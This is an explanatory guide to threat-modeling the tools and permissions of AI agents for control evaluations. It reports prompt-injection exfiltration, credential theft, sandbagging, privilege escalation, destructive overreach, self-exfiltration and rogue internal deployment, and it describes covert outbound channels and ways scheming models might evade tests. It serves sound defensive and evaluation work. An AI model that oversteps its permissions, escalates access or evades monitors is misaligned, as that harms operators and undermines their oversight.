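# Threat-modeling new agent tools and permissions for control evaluations

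## What a scaffold adds to a model, and what a control evaluation assumes

Threat modeling means working out in advance who could harm a system, how, and what would stop them. AI agents are an unusual case because the system itself might do the harm. An AI agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it act. Whenever a developer gives an agent a new tool or permission, it can do damage that earlier tests didn't cover. Red teams, the people or models that play the adversary in a test, use threat models to decide what the next tests must include.

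If a coding agent can only read one repository and propose edits, and an engineer checks each edit before deciding whether to merge it, then a reviewer assessing what harm the agent could do essentially only has to settle whether bad code could get past the engineer. The developer might then add three things so that the agent can test its own work: a shell, which runs commands on a machine; a credential, which is a key, token or account that proves to a system that its holder may act; and the right to launch jobs on a shared computing cluster. The model is the same, but the reviewer now has questions that the agent's earlier test results can't answer. Which account do the shell's commands run under, and what other credentials are in files that account can read? Does the credential give access only to the service the developer intended? Can the agent cancel other people's jobs as well as start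 its own? Does a job run with the agent's authority or with more, and does it keep running after the session ends? Can anything on the cluster send data out of the company?

### From model to agent

The model is a trained network that takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file by itself. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a loop. In each round of the loop, the model writes a request, the scaffold carries it out, and the result goes into the model's input for the next round. A tool is a function the scaffold lets the model call, such as one that runs a command or sends a message. In *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the scaffold a "harness" and says a tool's risk depends on the data it can access, the state it can modify, and whether it can communicate outside set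 boundaries. A shell with an open network connection is risky in all three ways.

Two further terms, affordance and permission, need more care. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the evaluation organization Apollo Research, build a framework on them in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report on how people might lose the ability to direct or stop advanced AI systems. They would have preferred to start from a model's capabilities and tendencies, but researchers have not agreed on which capabilities would lead to such a loss or at what level any of them becomes dangerous. The report therefore focuses on three things outside the model that a developer can change today.

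The deployment context combines the environment and the use. A system that transliterates archival documents for an army and one that helps the army select targets share an environment but have very different risks. Affordances are the resources and opportunities the environment offers for affecting the world, whether or not anyone intended them. Permissions are authorizations to use those affordances, and may come from a person, a policy or a credential. An agent can have one without the other. Stix and colleagues give the example of a system that can reach and read a social media site but has no permission to publish there. They also describe the reverse case, in which a system has permission to publish but cannot reach the site.

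Stix and colleagues recommend that the developer first ask whether the task needs each affordance. If it does, the developer should list every action the affordance could enable, with the bad consequences of each, and use permissions to narrow it as far as is feasible. The developer should also consider that a more advanced system may talk a poorly informed user into granting further affordances. Permissions should be kept to the minimum the task requires, which security engineers call least privilege. The developer should weigh the benefits of any wider permission against the human oversight it removes, and again allow for manipulation. The coding agent, for example, might submit jobs to a queue, where a person releases them. Stix and colleagues concede that such limits make a system less useful, so commercial and strategic pressure will work against them, and that a sufficiently advanced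 system might get around them.

An agent without permission to publish may be unable to publish because its account is read-only, or it may only have been instructed not to. The difference seldom matters with a cooperative agent, but a hostile one can ignore its instructions, so only the read-only account counts. The reviewer therefore has to establish the agent's effective permissions, meaning what its process can actually do rather than what the tool's description says. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) draws the same distinction between instructions, training and classifiers, which affect what an agent tends to do, and sandboxes and network rules, which set what it is able to do. A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to limit what code run by the agent can access.

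### What the testers take for granted

A threat model specifies assets, an adversary, means and limits. For the coding agent, the assets include source code, other teams' jobs, stored credentials and, at an AI company, model weights. The adversary is whoever might go after these assets, with an assumed level of skill and an assumed aim. The means are the tools, permissions and knowledge the adversary can use, and the limits are whatever stands in the way, such as a sandbox or a human reviewer. The means and limits determine the agent's reach and blast radius. Its reach is every system, file, identity and person it can affect, directly or indirectly. Its blast radius is the harm still possible within that reach after accounting for existing limits.

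A control evaluation tests whether safeguards would prevent serious harm if the model were trying to cause it. In *How to evaluate control measures for AI agents?*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes it as a game between a red team, which builds models that try to cause harm and get past the safeguards, and a blue team, which runs the safeguards. If even these models cannot cause an unacceptable outcome, the developer has evidence that the deployment is safe.

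In a control evaluation, testers assume for the sake of the test that the model has bad intent, and they measure what it could achieve. Many other safety tests measure how often a model misbehaves, and a model that hides its aims could pass them by behaving well while watched. The result of a control evaluation doesn't depend on judging the model's motives, and it doesn't show how likely bad intent is. Opinions on that likelihood differ widely. Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?* puts the chance that models will deceptively pursue their own goals, before AI makes human workers obsolete, at about 25%, with a question mark after the number. Someone who puts it at 2% can run the same evaluation but will put fewer resources into safeguards.

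There is more disagreement about how skilled an adversary to assume. UK AISI argues that developers can use what they know of a model's limitations to choose less demanding safeguards, instead of defending against the best attack a human expert could devise. This is sensible as long as the limitations are real. Redwood Research points out that a scheming model might underperform on purpose when tested, so the developer would be relying on a weakness that does not exist. This objection matters more for more capable models, and overestimating a model's skill is a less serious mistake for a red team than underestimating it.

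Because a control evaluation assumes that the model intends harm, its result also depends more heavily on a complete list of the means available to the model. Suppose that jobs on the cluster run with wider permissions than the agent that launched them, and nobody has noticed. The red team will not try that route, so the safeguards will pass without being tested against an attack that could defeat them.

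### Three adversaries, one list of permissions

An agent can do harm without intending to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes how the company's coding agent decides which actions need approval. It gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: overeagerness, honest mistakes, planted instructions, and a misaligned model, meaning one with a goal of its own. The first two describe a well-meaning agent that oversteps, so there are three adversaries to plan for.

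The outsider plants instructions in something the agent will read, a technique known as prompt injection. An outside party disclosed such a case to Anthropic involving Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an access key that the attacker controlled. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because the traffic went to Anthropic's address, which the product needs in order to work. Anthropic concluded that allowing an address means granting every function available there. This amounts to taking the inventory of possible actions that Stix and colleagues ask for, but after the fact.

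A well-meaning agent can cause harm without an attacker. In a case that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user wrote "cancel my job". The agent queried the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although that job could have belonged to someone else.

An agent with an aim of its own might use the same cluster access to start a copy of the model under a different scaffold that no monitor watches. Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* ranks unmonitored copies inside the company's datacenter above theft of the model's weights, because an internal copy could have far more computing power and privileged access. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) list behaviors that researchers have observed in test settings, including sabotage, attempts by models to copy out their own weights, and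 covert privilege escalation, in which a model gains authority that nobody granted. They add that behavior in an artificial, adversarial environment may not carry over to deployment. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not see misaligned models in practice, but that was before the incidents that developers disclosed from July on.

One list of permissions serves for all three, because what the agent's process can read, change, send and start doesn't depend on the motive. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included a step that sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Defenses that compare an action with the user's wishes could not have caught this, because the user had typed the request. Keeping the credential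 file out of the agent's reach and blocking the outgoing connection would have worked, and both measures would work equally well against an agent that went looking for keys on its own initiative. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, argues more generally that most work on AI as an attacker's instrument would also help if a model began to attack with nobody directing it.

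However, the scenarios need different tests. The outsider depends on a channel that carries untrusted text to the agent, so a tester has to supply that text. Closing the channel ends the scenario even if the agent keeps its permissions. The overstepping agent has no reason to hide. To provoke it, a tester needs a vague request or an obstacle, such as an expired login when another key is available. The agent with its own aim may wait for a good moment, prefer the path with the least supervision and spread the work over many harmless-looking steps. Ordinary tasks may never bring out this behavior, so a tester has to imitate it deliberately.

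Results from one scenario therefore do not carry over to another. Anthropic tested the automated check that approves or blocks Claude Code's actions on two sets of dangerous actions. The check missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions but only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts at exfiltration (moving data, credentials or model weights somewhere they are not allowed to go). The first sample is small, but the misses that Anthropic examined help explain the gap. In most of them, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. That error arises when a helpful agent acts on a loosely worded request, so a test built only from blatant theft would be unlikely to reveal it.

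### How far the insider comparison goes

Organizations have long dealt with people who do harm through legitimate access. Pistillo and colleagues define insider risk by two elements, authorized access and a harmful action, and stress that the usual US government definitions cover harm done "wittingly or unwittingly". All three adversaries meet that definition. Pistillo and colleagues also call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by human staff, and observe that most existing insider programs apply only to people, so a misaligned model may fall outside them.

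*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) draws on personnel security, the field that vets and monitors employees, to compare human and AI insiders on several characteristics. Two of these distinguish the three adversaries: intentionality (whether the insider knowingly does something illicit) and external influence (whether someone outside directs the insider). The agent that follows planted instructions is under external influence, the overstepping agent lacks intent, and the agent with its own aim has intent and directs itself.

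The comparison explains well why access matters, but it is a poor guide to which safeguards will work, and "functionally indistinguishable" is an overstatement here. For example, review by a colleague works better among humans. Redwood Research considers it very unlikely that even 10% of a company's employees are spies, so a randomly chosen reviewer is probably honest. Copies of one model offer no such assurance, because a model that schemes in one setting may well scheme in others, including when it reviews another copy's work. Google DeepMind's *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (2026) contrasts a rate of insider threats below 0.1% among human employees with one that could be close to 100% among internally deployed agents. The speed and volume of agents' work add to the problem, because a few catastrophic actions are easier to hide among a very large number of ordinary ones.

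Deterrence also works less well on an agent than on an employee, who risks dismissal and prosecution for sabotage. An agent has no career to lose, and Martin and Mercer find it unclear whether anyone could hold an AI meaningfully accountable. They instead consider deterring the outsiders who might recruit or manipulate an AI. They say none of the usual pre-hiring checks (identity documents, criminal record, work history) has a direct equivalent for a model, though test results and records of past misconduct might one day play a similar part.

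Some of the differences between spies and models favor the defender. Spies have private time to plan, can meet one another and their handlers outside work, and can touch the hardware. A developer can restrict what a model knows, erase its memory and stage the same temptation in many variations. According to Redwood Research, catching a scheming model even once could help enormously, because researchers can then run follow-up experiments on it, whereas arresting one spy may leave the others in place. Control evaluations depend on being able to give a model the same test a thousand times with no memory of the earlier rounds, which no employer could do with an employee.

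### How quickly access has grown

Human employees tend to accumulate access because they keep their old rights when they change roles, which security staff call privilege creep. Martin and Mercer warned in 2025 that an AI insider might cause something similar by telling a manager that it needed more access to do its job. So far developers have expanded access with little persuasion. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that it routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused outright a year earlier, and that its developers were more productive as a result. Anthropic divides the risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. It reported that training and safeguards had steadily reduced the likelihood, but that the possible damage only grows as capabilities and access expand.

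*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a near miss at the company. In a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a cluster runs its programs, and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of processors. The automated check flagged the commands before they ran.

People outside the company also give agents more access than they may realize. Claude Code at first relied on users to approve each risky step, and in May 2026 Anthropic reported that they approved about 93% of requests. By August its figure was 97%, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic also replaced one approval request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, and only about 5% of those who had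 already seen fifty or more requests did. Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing manual approval with its automated check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so real users may be somewhat more careful.

The settings files do not have that weakness because they record what people chose for their own machines. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Five percent allowed any command. Another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which Anthropic regards as essentially equivalent because a Python program can run any command the shell can.

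## Listing what the agent can do and reach

As the Python rule shows, a reviewer can't reliably tell what an agent can do from the names of its tools and permissions. The reviewer therefore needs a written inventory of what the agent can read, change, contact and start. The inventory has to distinguish declared, effective and reachable permissions.

The permissions declared in a tool's description or settings can differ from the agent's effective permissions. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found this gap in tests of Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, three coding agents that run in a terminal. The access checks were in individual tools and did not cover the whole process, so an agent could use the shell to make a file change that the file tool had refused.

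Reachable permissions belong to another system or person that the agent can cause to act. Suppose the coding agent cannot deploy software but can edit a script that the build server later runs, and the build server's account can deploy. The agent can then deploy software through the build server, even though nothing in its own account's settings looks wrong.

### Working outward from the declared tools

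The reviewer starts with the tools that the scaffold offers the model. Many come through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard that lets programs called servers provide tools to the application running the agent. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), allows a server to change its list of tools over time and to show different tools to callers with different authorization. The reviewer should therefore request the list with the agent's own credentials and date the copy. The reviewer should also add functions built into the scaffold, such as a file editor, because they don't appear in any server's list.

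Tools in the same scaffold can run under different identities, so the reviewer has to find out which identity each one uses. A local tool usually runs as the person who launched the agent, and Li and colleagues stress that by default the model's output is carried out with that person's full authority. A remote tool often runs under a service account on its own server, and that account may have wider rights than the user.

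The reviewer should next list the credentials that each identity holds or inherits. These may be in environment variables, configuration files or the login session of whoever started the agent. Some credentials can create others. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) says that a single valid call can produce a lasting credential, a new execution environment or a new account, with effects that outlive the call. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security teams, says that stopping a task may leave a token it obtained still valid, and that revoking the token does not stop work already underway. The reviewer should therefore record both how an operator would stop a task and how they would revoke its tokens.

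The network addresses a tool can reach depend on where its code runs. A shell inside a sandbox and a search tool on a vendor's server run on different networks, even if the same agent calls both. The reviewer also needs to know what functions each permitted address offers, because the theft through Claude Cowork used an address that the product needed.

Writable state is whatever the agent can change that remains after the call, including files, code, database rows, tickets, and its own memory. For each item, the reviewer asks who or what will later read or execute it, which may be the agent itself. Li and colleagues found that all three coding agents they tested loaded a forged transcript entry as a message from the user when resuming a saved session. They also observe that agents write their own audit logs. A folder of session records therefore belongs in the inventory, and its readers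 include the agent's next session and any monitor that relies on the records.

The agent may also be able to start things that run on their own, such as cluster jobs, scheduled tasks and sub-agents (other agents that take over part of its work). In the tests by Li and colleagues, sub-agents inherited their parent's permissions, and a task that the scaffold reported as stopped could still be running. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related failure, in which sub-agents keep running unseen after someone terminates the agent supervising them. For anything the agent can start, the inventory should give the identity it runs under, its time limit and how to stop it.

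The last step is to list the people the agent can message and what each of them can do. An engineer who grants access on request extends the agent's reach much as a build server does. The list may include people who don't use the agent, such as on-call staff who receive its alerts or outside maintainers who receive its proposed changes.

The reviewer can check the inventory for omissions by comparing it with someone else's list. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a study of open agent systems, identifies nine "capability surfaces" that an agent may affect, including files, processes, credentials, cloud resources, code repositories, memory stores and physical devices. One tool call can expose several of them. If the inventory has no entry for a surface, the reviewer should be able to explain why.

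### The record for a single tool

Each tool gets a record with nine fields. The example below is for an invented tool called "install packages", which adds ready-made software components to a project. The agent works in a sandbox whose network rule permits connections only to an internal mirror, which stores copies of public packages for the whole company.

| Field | Entry for "install packages" |
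|---|---|
| Tool | Declared as "adds the named packages to the project"; runs inside the sandbox |
| Identity | The sandbox account; the mirror fetches packages under its own service account |
| Assets read | The project's dependency list, plus every file the sandbox account can read, because packages can run code while they install |
| Assets changed | The project's environment and the mirror's stored copies, plus every file the sandbox account can write |
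| Destinations | The mirror directly; the public package registry through the mirror |
| Persistence | Installed packages last until someone rebuilds the sandbox; the mirror keeps its copies for 90 days |
| Reversibility | Uninstalling removes a package's files but does not undo what its code did or recall data already sent |
| Who else shares it | Forty other projects and the build server use the same mirror |
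| What the other end can itself reach | The mirror has open internet access and holds a credential for publishing internal packages |

A reviewer reading the sandbox's settings would conclude that the agent has no internet access. The sandbox itself has none, but the agent can make the mirror send requests to the internet, and anything that ends up in the mirror may reach forty other projects. The red team can see from the record that the mirror has a publishing credential, but not whether the agent could misuse it, so somebody has to find out.

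The entry for reversibility should record whether an effect can be undone, what would undo it, who could do it, how they would learn that it was necessary, and what would remain afterwards. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight for 900 euros and a hotel for 700 on a budget of 1,500. The agent can cancel the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. In another example, a company withdraws an offer after a supplier has acted on it, which does not undo the supplier's action. The paper also shows that an agent's software may be unable to determine whether an effect occurred, for instance when a payment goes through but the acknowledgment is lost.

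When the reviewer cannot fill in a field, it is safest to write "unknown" and assume the worst until someone finds out, because readers may mistake an empty field for an absence of risk.

### Four ways to fill in the record

Reading tool manifests, the files or messages that describe each tool, is the easiest way to start, but it covers only declared permissions. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the descriptions are wrong, using a language model to compare them with the underlying code for 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. About 10% of the tools had a mismatch, and 35% of the servers had at least one such tool. On 400 description-code pairs checked by hand, the paper's method found 97% of the mismatches, and 96% of the mismatches it reported were real.

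The 10% figure includes many errors that hardly matter to a red team. The most common mismatch was a description that overstated what the code could do. Undisclosed side effects were the main problem in about a quarter of the cases, or roughly 3% of the tools that had a description to check. Some of these are serious. One tool described as converting a local PDF file uploaded the file to an outside service. Another, described as saving generated code to a file, also changed the file's permissions. Overstated descriptions become dangerous when the missing function is a safeguard. A trading tool was described as requiring the user's explicit approval before placing an order, but its code placed the order immediately.

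Even accurate tool descriptions tend to leave out information a reviewer needs. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined 1,856 tools and found security-relevant guidance in only 7% of their descriptions.

Querying access-control settings means looking up what a given identity may do in each system. This finds permissions that the agent has never used and that aren't listed in any tool description. However, each system's settings cover only that system, so a cloud provider's settings won't show that a file the agent can read contains a password for a separate database. The settings also don't show whether a sandbox or firewall would block an action they allow.

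A reviewer can settle such questions by trying harmless reads, writes and connections in the live environment from inside the agent's own process. Running the same probes from an administrator's terminal would test the administrator's permissions instead. Li and colleagues ran such experiments on 25 protection mechanisms for which documentation could not show whether code enforced the boundary. The results confirmed their earlier analysis, which relied on careful reading, for 16 mechanisms, made it more precise for seven and overturned it for two. In those two cases, they had classed a protection as missing when it existed in a weak form.

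A successful probe proves that the agent has a permission, but a probe can also fail because a service is down or a login has expired. Reviewers can't safely try the most destructive actions in a live system, and they won't try routes that nobody has thought of. A developer could have a model suggest and run the probes, which would probably widen the search. But if the control evaluation treats that same model as a possible adversary, the model might leave out things it finds, so the developer can use its report to add entries to the inventory but shouldn't use it to remove any.

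Logs show what agents have done, including any contact with destinations that no manifest lists. OpenAI distinguishes three sources: access gateway logs, which show what action an agent attempted and with what authority; machine logs, which show the state of the agent and its surroundings at the time; and scaffold logs, which help explain the action's purpose and which credentials the agent used. But logs don't cover new tools or permissions that no agent has used, and an agent with its own aim might deliberately leave such a permission unused until it needs it. Logs that the agent can edit are also not a reliable record of what it did.

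Applying the four methods to the agent alone doesn't fill in the field for what the system at the other end can reach. To fill it in, the reviewer has to go to the owner of the mirror, the build server or the ticket system and repeat the exercise for that system's identity. How far to follow the chain is a question about combinations of tools, but one step beyond the agent is a sensible minimum for the inventory.

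### How far to trust tool annotations

MCP servers can declare a tool's risks in a standard way, but the declarations aren't reliable enough to save the reviewer much of this work. A server can attach four optional hints to a tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with outside parties. In a post on these hints, the Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) warn that a server can mark a tool as read-only and delete files anyway. The specification therefore requires applications to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and a missing hint defaults to the riskiest value.

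Many tools have no annotations. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found that 58.8% of 2,766 tools had none, and that each server had annotated either all of its tools or none. Trofimov and Novikov checked 98,291 tools for annotations, 45% of them from a single publisher. Among the other publishers' tools, 47.2% had no annotations. Only about 3% of tools declared a destructive operation, whether or not that publisher's tools were included.

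That 3% is not reassuring, because destructive tools are neither rare nor well labeled, according to *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Yao and colleagues sampled 1,000 code repositories from the official MCP registry and counted a tool as destructive if some call could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. They estimate that 70% of destructive tools have neither a destructive annotation nor a confirmation step on the server. The 95% interval is wide (43% to 88%) because their automated search missed most destructive tools and they had to estimate the rest from 40 repositories whose tools they listed in full.

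Some destructive tools are also labeled as safe. Yao and colleagues calculated what would happen if every application asked the user before calling any tool not marked read-only or non-destructive. Of the destructive tools their search flagged, 5.4% would still run without approval because of a false label. Including the tools the search missed raised the figure to at least 10.6%.

Even a correct warning may have no effect. Yao and colleagues traced the default behavior of 41 open-source applications and developer kits that connect models to MCP tools. Thirty-two had no approval step for an ordinary tool call, and in 39 of the 41, a hint marking the tool as destructive changed nothing. Some widely used closed-source products do ask for approval. When the researchers added seven of them, based on their documentation, the share of application-tool pairings in which a destructive tool ran without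 enforced approval fell from 60.7% to 47.5%.

In a live test, Yao and colleagues planted an instruction to delete an extra note and gave it to five low-cost models. How often the models followed it varied greatly, and one never did. Because control evaluations assume that the model will try, the results of the attempts are more relevant. When an annotation was the only safeguard, all 180 attempted deletions succeeded. Another version of the tool required the caller to set a confirmation flag, and the models generally set it themselves, doing so in 127 of 169 attempts even when the planted text did not mention the flag. The inventory should not count a confirmation as a limit if the model can supply it, since a hostile model would do so.

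A destructive hint in a tool's annotations is a good reason to look closely at the tool. A read-only hint justifies less scrutiny only if the developer runs the server or has checked its code, and if the agent cannot edit that code or its configuration. A coding agent sometimes can, which means it could change the annotation itself.

Even when accurate, a read-only hint indicates only whether a tool changes anything. A read-only tool can still send requests to outside parties when it fetches web pages, or return a password when it reads files. The hints also don't cover which identity a tool runs under or who else shares the service, and Trofimov and Novikov note that none of them covers how to undo an effect.

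### Channels that are easy to forget

Google's *Focus on Agents*, part of the company's AI security guidance, lists several outbound channels that are less obvious to reviewers than sending tools such as email. An agent can disclose data by sharing a document, by opening a web address that contains the data, or through an image link in its answer, which the user's application follows to display the picture. Google also warns that application logs may store entire interactions, including whatever the agent retrieved from connected tools. Anyone who can read the logs can then read that data, even if they had no access to the original.

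Name lookups are a lower-level channel than any of these. Before a program connects to a named address, it sends a query to a name server to translate the name, and the name server may forward that query to a server that an outsider controls. The name in the query can carry information out, even if a firewall then blocks the connection. This works only if the sandbox can look up outside names, which many sandboxes allow because ordinary software relies on it.

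Telemetry is the usage and error reports that software sends to its maker. Shi and colleagues give the example of a weather tool that also stores each city the user asks about and reports the query as an analytics event. Developers often add such reporting for good reasons and don't think of it as a function of the tool. Telemetry becomes a channel when the agent can influence a report's text and the report leaves the organization.

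A cache keeps the results of earlier requests so that later ones run faster. If the agent and a build server share a cache, the build server may receive what the agent put there. A cache can also outlast the agent's sandbox, so the agent may leave something for a later session that was supposed to start clean. The mirror in the package example is both shared and persistent.

A reviewer can find these channels by recording all traffic from the sandbox during ordinary work and accounting for every destination, then resetting the sandbox and checking for anything that remains. The reviewer should add each channel to the record of the tool that opens it and note whether any monitor covers it.

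### Singapore's capability-based method

An organization with hundreds of agents may not be able to fill in a nine-field record for every tool. The Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework, developed by Singapore's Government Technology Agency, is a lighter method that starts from kinds of action. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) argue that tools are the wrong unit of analysis because many search tools do much the same thing, a single GitHub connection supports a wide range of actions, and rules for each tool would soon be out of date.

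ARC divides capabilities into three groups. Cognitive capabilities include planning and delegating to other agents. Interaction capabilities include searching the internet, making payments and issuing official communications. Operational capabilities include running code, managing files and changing system settings. The framework also considers an agent's components, such as its model and memory, and the design of the whole system, such as its access controls. According to GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, a website for organizations that want to adopt the method, baseline risks apply to every agent, and each capability adds its own risks.

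The working document is a risk register, in which each entry links a component, design feature or capability to a possible failure and the resulting harm. For example, an agent that can manage files and data might overwrite database tables, through its own error or outside manipulation. Developers list their agent's capabilities on a form, which a central team checks. Each applicable risk is then scored from one to five, separately for impact and likelihood, and the organization must apply controls to the risks that reach its chosen thresholds.

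Khoo and colleagues give two invented agents as examples. The first is a research assistant that plans, converses and searches the web. It has 38 applicable risks, of which 10 pass the thresholds, and these call for 17 controls. The second builds and deploys simple web applications, and it also runs code and manages files and systems. It has 48 applicable risks, of which 25 pass, partly because its owner set a lower threshold for likelihood. Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI* reports that Singapore's national framework refers organizations to ARC for sample controls.

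ARC is good at sorting many agents quickly and at making developers think about risk before they build, but it is less suited to preparing a control evaluation. It treats "code execution" as one capability whether the code runs in an empty sandbox or on a machine with access to production. Khoo and colleagues also suggest judging likelihood partly by how easily others could repeat a failure, and keeping only risks that research or real cases support. But a control evaluation assumes that the model is trying to cause harm, so an attack that nobody has yet seen may still belong in the test. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that risks from interactions between capabilities can remain after the controls are in place. A developer could sensibly use ARC to decide which agents need a full inventory first.

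### The general shell, reach and blast radius

A skeptic could object that listing what an agent can do and reach is pointless once it has a general shell. The objection is largely right about tool lists. Through a shell the agent can edit files, install packages, call web services and write new tools for itself, so listing thirty other tools adds little. The refused file change that went through the shell is a good example. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol likewise regard unrestrained shell access as enough for one planted instruction to lead to exfiltration, whatever other tools the agent has.

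A threat model should list what the agent can reach as well as its tools. Suppose two agents each have a shell and no other tools. One runs in a sandbox with a scratch disk and no network, and the other runs on an engineer's laptop with the engineer's cloud login. Only the second could delete a production database. A shell can run almost any command, but the reviewer can still list the identity those commands run under and the credentials, files and network destinations available to them.

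Tools that run in the same process as the shell, with the same identity and network, can share the shell's record, which saves work and loses nothing because they add nothing to it. A tool needs its own record if it adds an identity, an asset or a destination that the shell lacks. For example, a messaging tool that runs on a separate server with its own account needs its own record, even if its description is shorter than the shell's.

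The objection is partly right. An agent skilled enough to find an unknown flaw in its sandbox can reach things that are not on any list people make in advance. An inventory is therefore a minimum estimate of what the agent can reach, and it probably misses more when the model is more capable.

Once the reviewer has listed what each deployment can reach, they can compare deployments using terms from OpenAI's guide. Its "reachable surface" and "effective blast radius" mean nearly the same as reach and blast radius. The guide also defines "maximum completed effect" as the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

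OpenAI applies these terms to an agent that summarizes customer cases and drafts replies. The agent can read sensitive records and prepare messages to outsiders, so its reachable surface is broad. If a person must approve each message, the agent cannot disclose data through messages on its own. But it has still read the records, and the data could still leave by other paths, such as a log or an image link. OpenAI therefore advises limiting both what the agent can read and where data can go.

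In a control evaluation, the maximum completed effect depends heavily on what counts as an independent decision. OpenAI asks what boundary would hold if the agent were mistaken or manipulated. A human approver who accepts nearly every request, as Claude Code's users did, is a weak boundary against an agent that is trying to get past it. A second copy of the same model might be no boundary. A cautious reviewer would work out the maximum completed effect twice, once with such approvals in place and once assuming the agent obtains them. If the second result is much worse, the deployment's safety depends mostly on the approval step, and the red team should test that step early.

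## Which harms each tool and permission makes possible

To turn the inventory into a threat model, the red team also needs a list of harms to look for, and has to work out which tools and permissions make each one possible.

### From eight pathways to four attack classes

One way to make the list is to start with the outcomes a developer most wants to prevent and ask what a model would have to do to cause them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) takes this approach to catastrophic outcomes and describes eight pathways. Six of them involve Anthropic's own use of its models, because the company expects its models to get many of their most powerful affordances there first. For each pathway, Anthropic judged how often the model would have to misbehave, how complex the misbehavior would be, and how much monitoring and similar safeguards would help. The last column below adds the attack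 class that fits best.

| Pathway | Frequency, complexity | Help from monitoring | Closest attack class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging (deliberately poor work) on safety research | High, low | Weak | Sabotage |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Low, high | Moderate | Sabotage |
| Backdoors in code for future misaligned models | Low, high | Moderate | Sabotage, then privilege escalation |
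| Poisoning the training data of future models | Moderate, moderate | Moderate | Sabotage |
| Self-exfiltration and autonomous operation | Low, high | Moderate | Exfiltration, then rogue deployment |
| Persistent rogue internal deployment | Moderate, high | Weak | Rogue deployment |
| Sabotage of research at other AI developers | Varied | Moderate | Sabotage |
| Sabotage of decisions in major governments | High, moderate | Weak | Sabotage |

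Anthropic counts all eight as sabotage. Its definition covers any case in which a model uses its affordances to exploit, manipulate or tamper with an organization's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. A narrower definition is more useful to a red team, because falsifying an experiment and copying model weights to an outside server require different affordances, and different limits would stop them. In the narrower sense, sabotage means deliberately damaging or corrupting work, systems or decisions that the agent is trusted with.

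Five of the eight pathways are sabotage in this sense, but they look very different. A sandbagging model might write slow code, pursue unpromising ideas and misdiagnose bugs without any single act standing out. In February Anthropic thought sandbagging was unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed for a given experiment or safeguard, because people still took part in all critical research. Targeted sabotage, by contrast, might consist of one damaging bug in an important experiment.

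Of the eight pathways on the current list, self-exfiltration is the only one in which something leaves the company. The model copies its weights to an outside server and then pays for or steals the computing power to keep running. An earlier version of the list, in the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has nine pathways, including leaks that sabotage the developer. A reviewer who used the current list as a checklist could easily overlook an agent that leaks source code or customer records, so exfiltration has to cover data and credentials as well as weights.

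Privilege escalation has no pathway of its own because Anthropic's pathways end in some larger harm, and escalation is usually a step toward it. In the backdoor pathway, for example, one model deliberately leaves a weakness in the code, and a later model uses it to gain access. Escalation still deserves a separate class because each success gives the agent more access and makes other harms possible. An agent can also escalate without planning a larger harm. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview reports that during training the model sometimes escalated its access within its execution environment when something blocked it. As far as Anthropic could tell, it did so to finish the task.

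In a persistent rogue internal deployment, the agent starts a copy or session of the model that runs inside the company without the usual safeguards. This fits none of the three classes, because the agent doesn't have to send anything outside the company or break anything at first, and it might not need new authority if it is already allowed to launch jobs. Anthropic counts a rogue deployment that lasts less than a few days as targeted sabotage, so the same act can change category depending on how long it goes unnoticed. It is simpler to treat rogue deployment as a fourth class. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) does much the same, as a pilot assessment of that one risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

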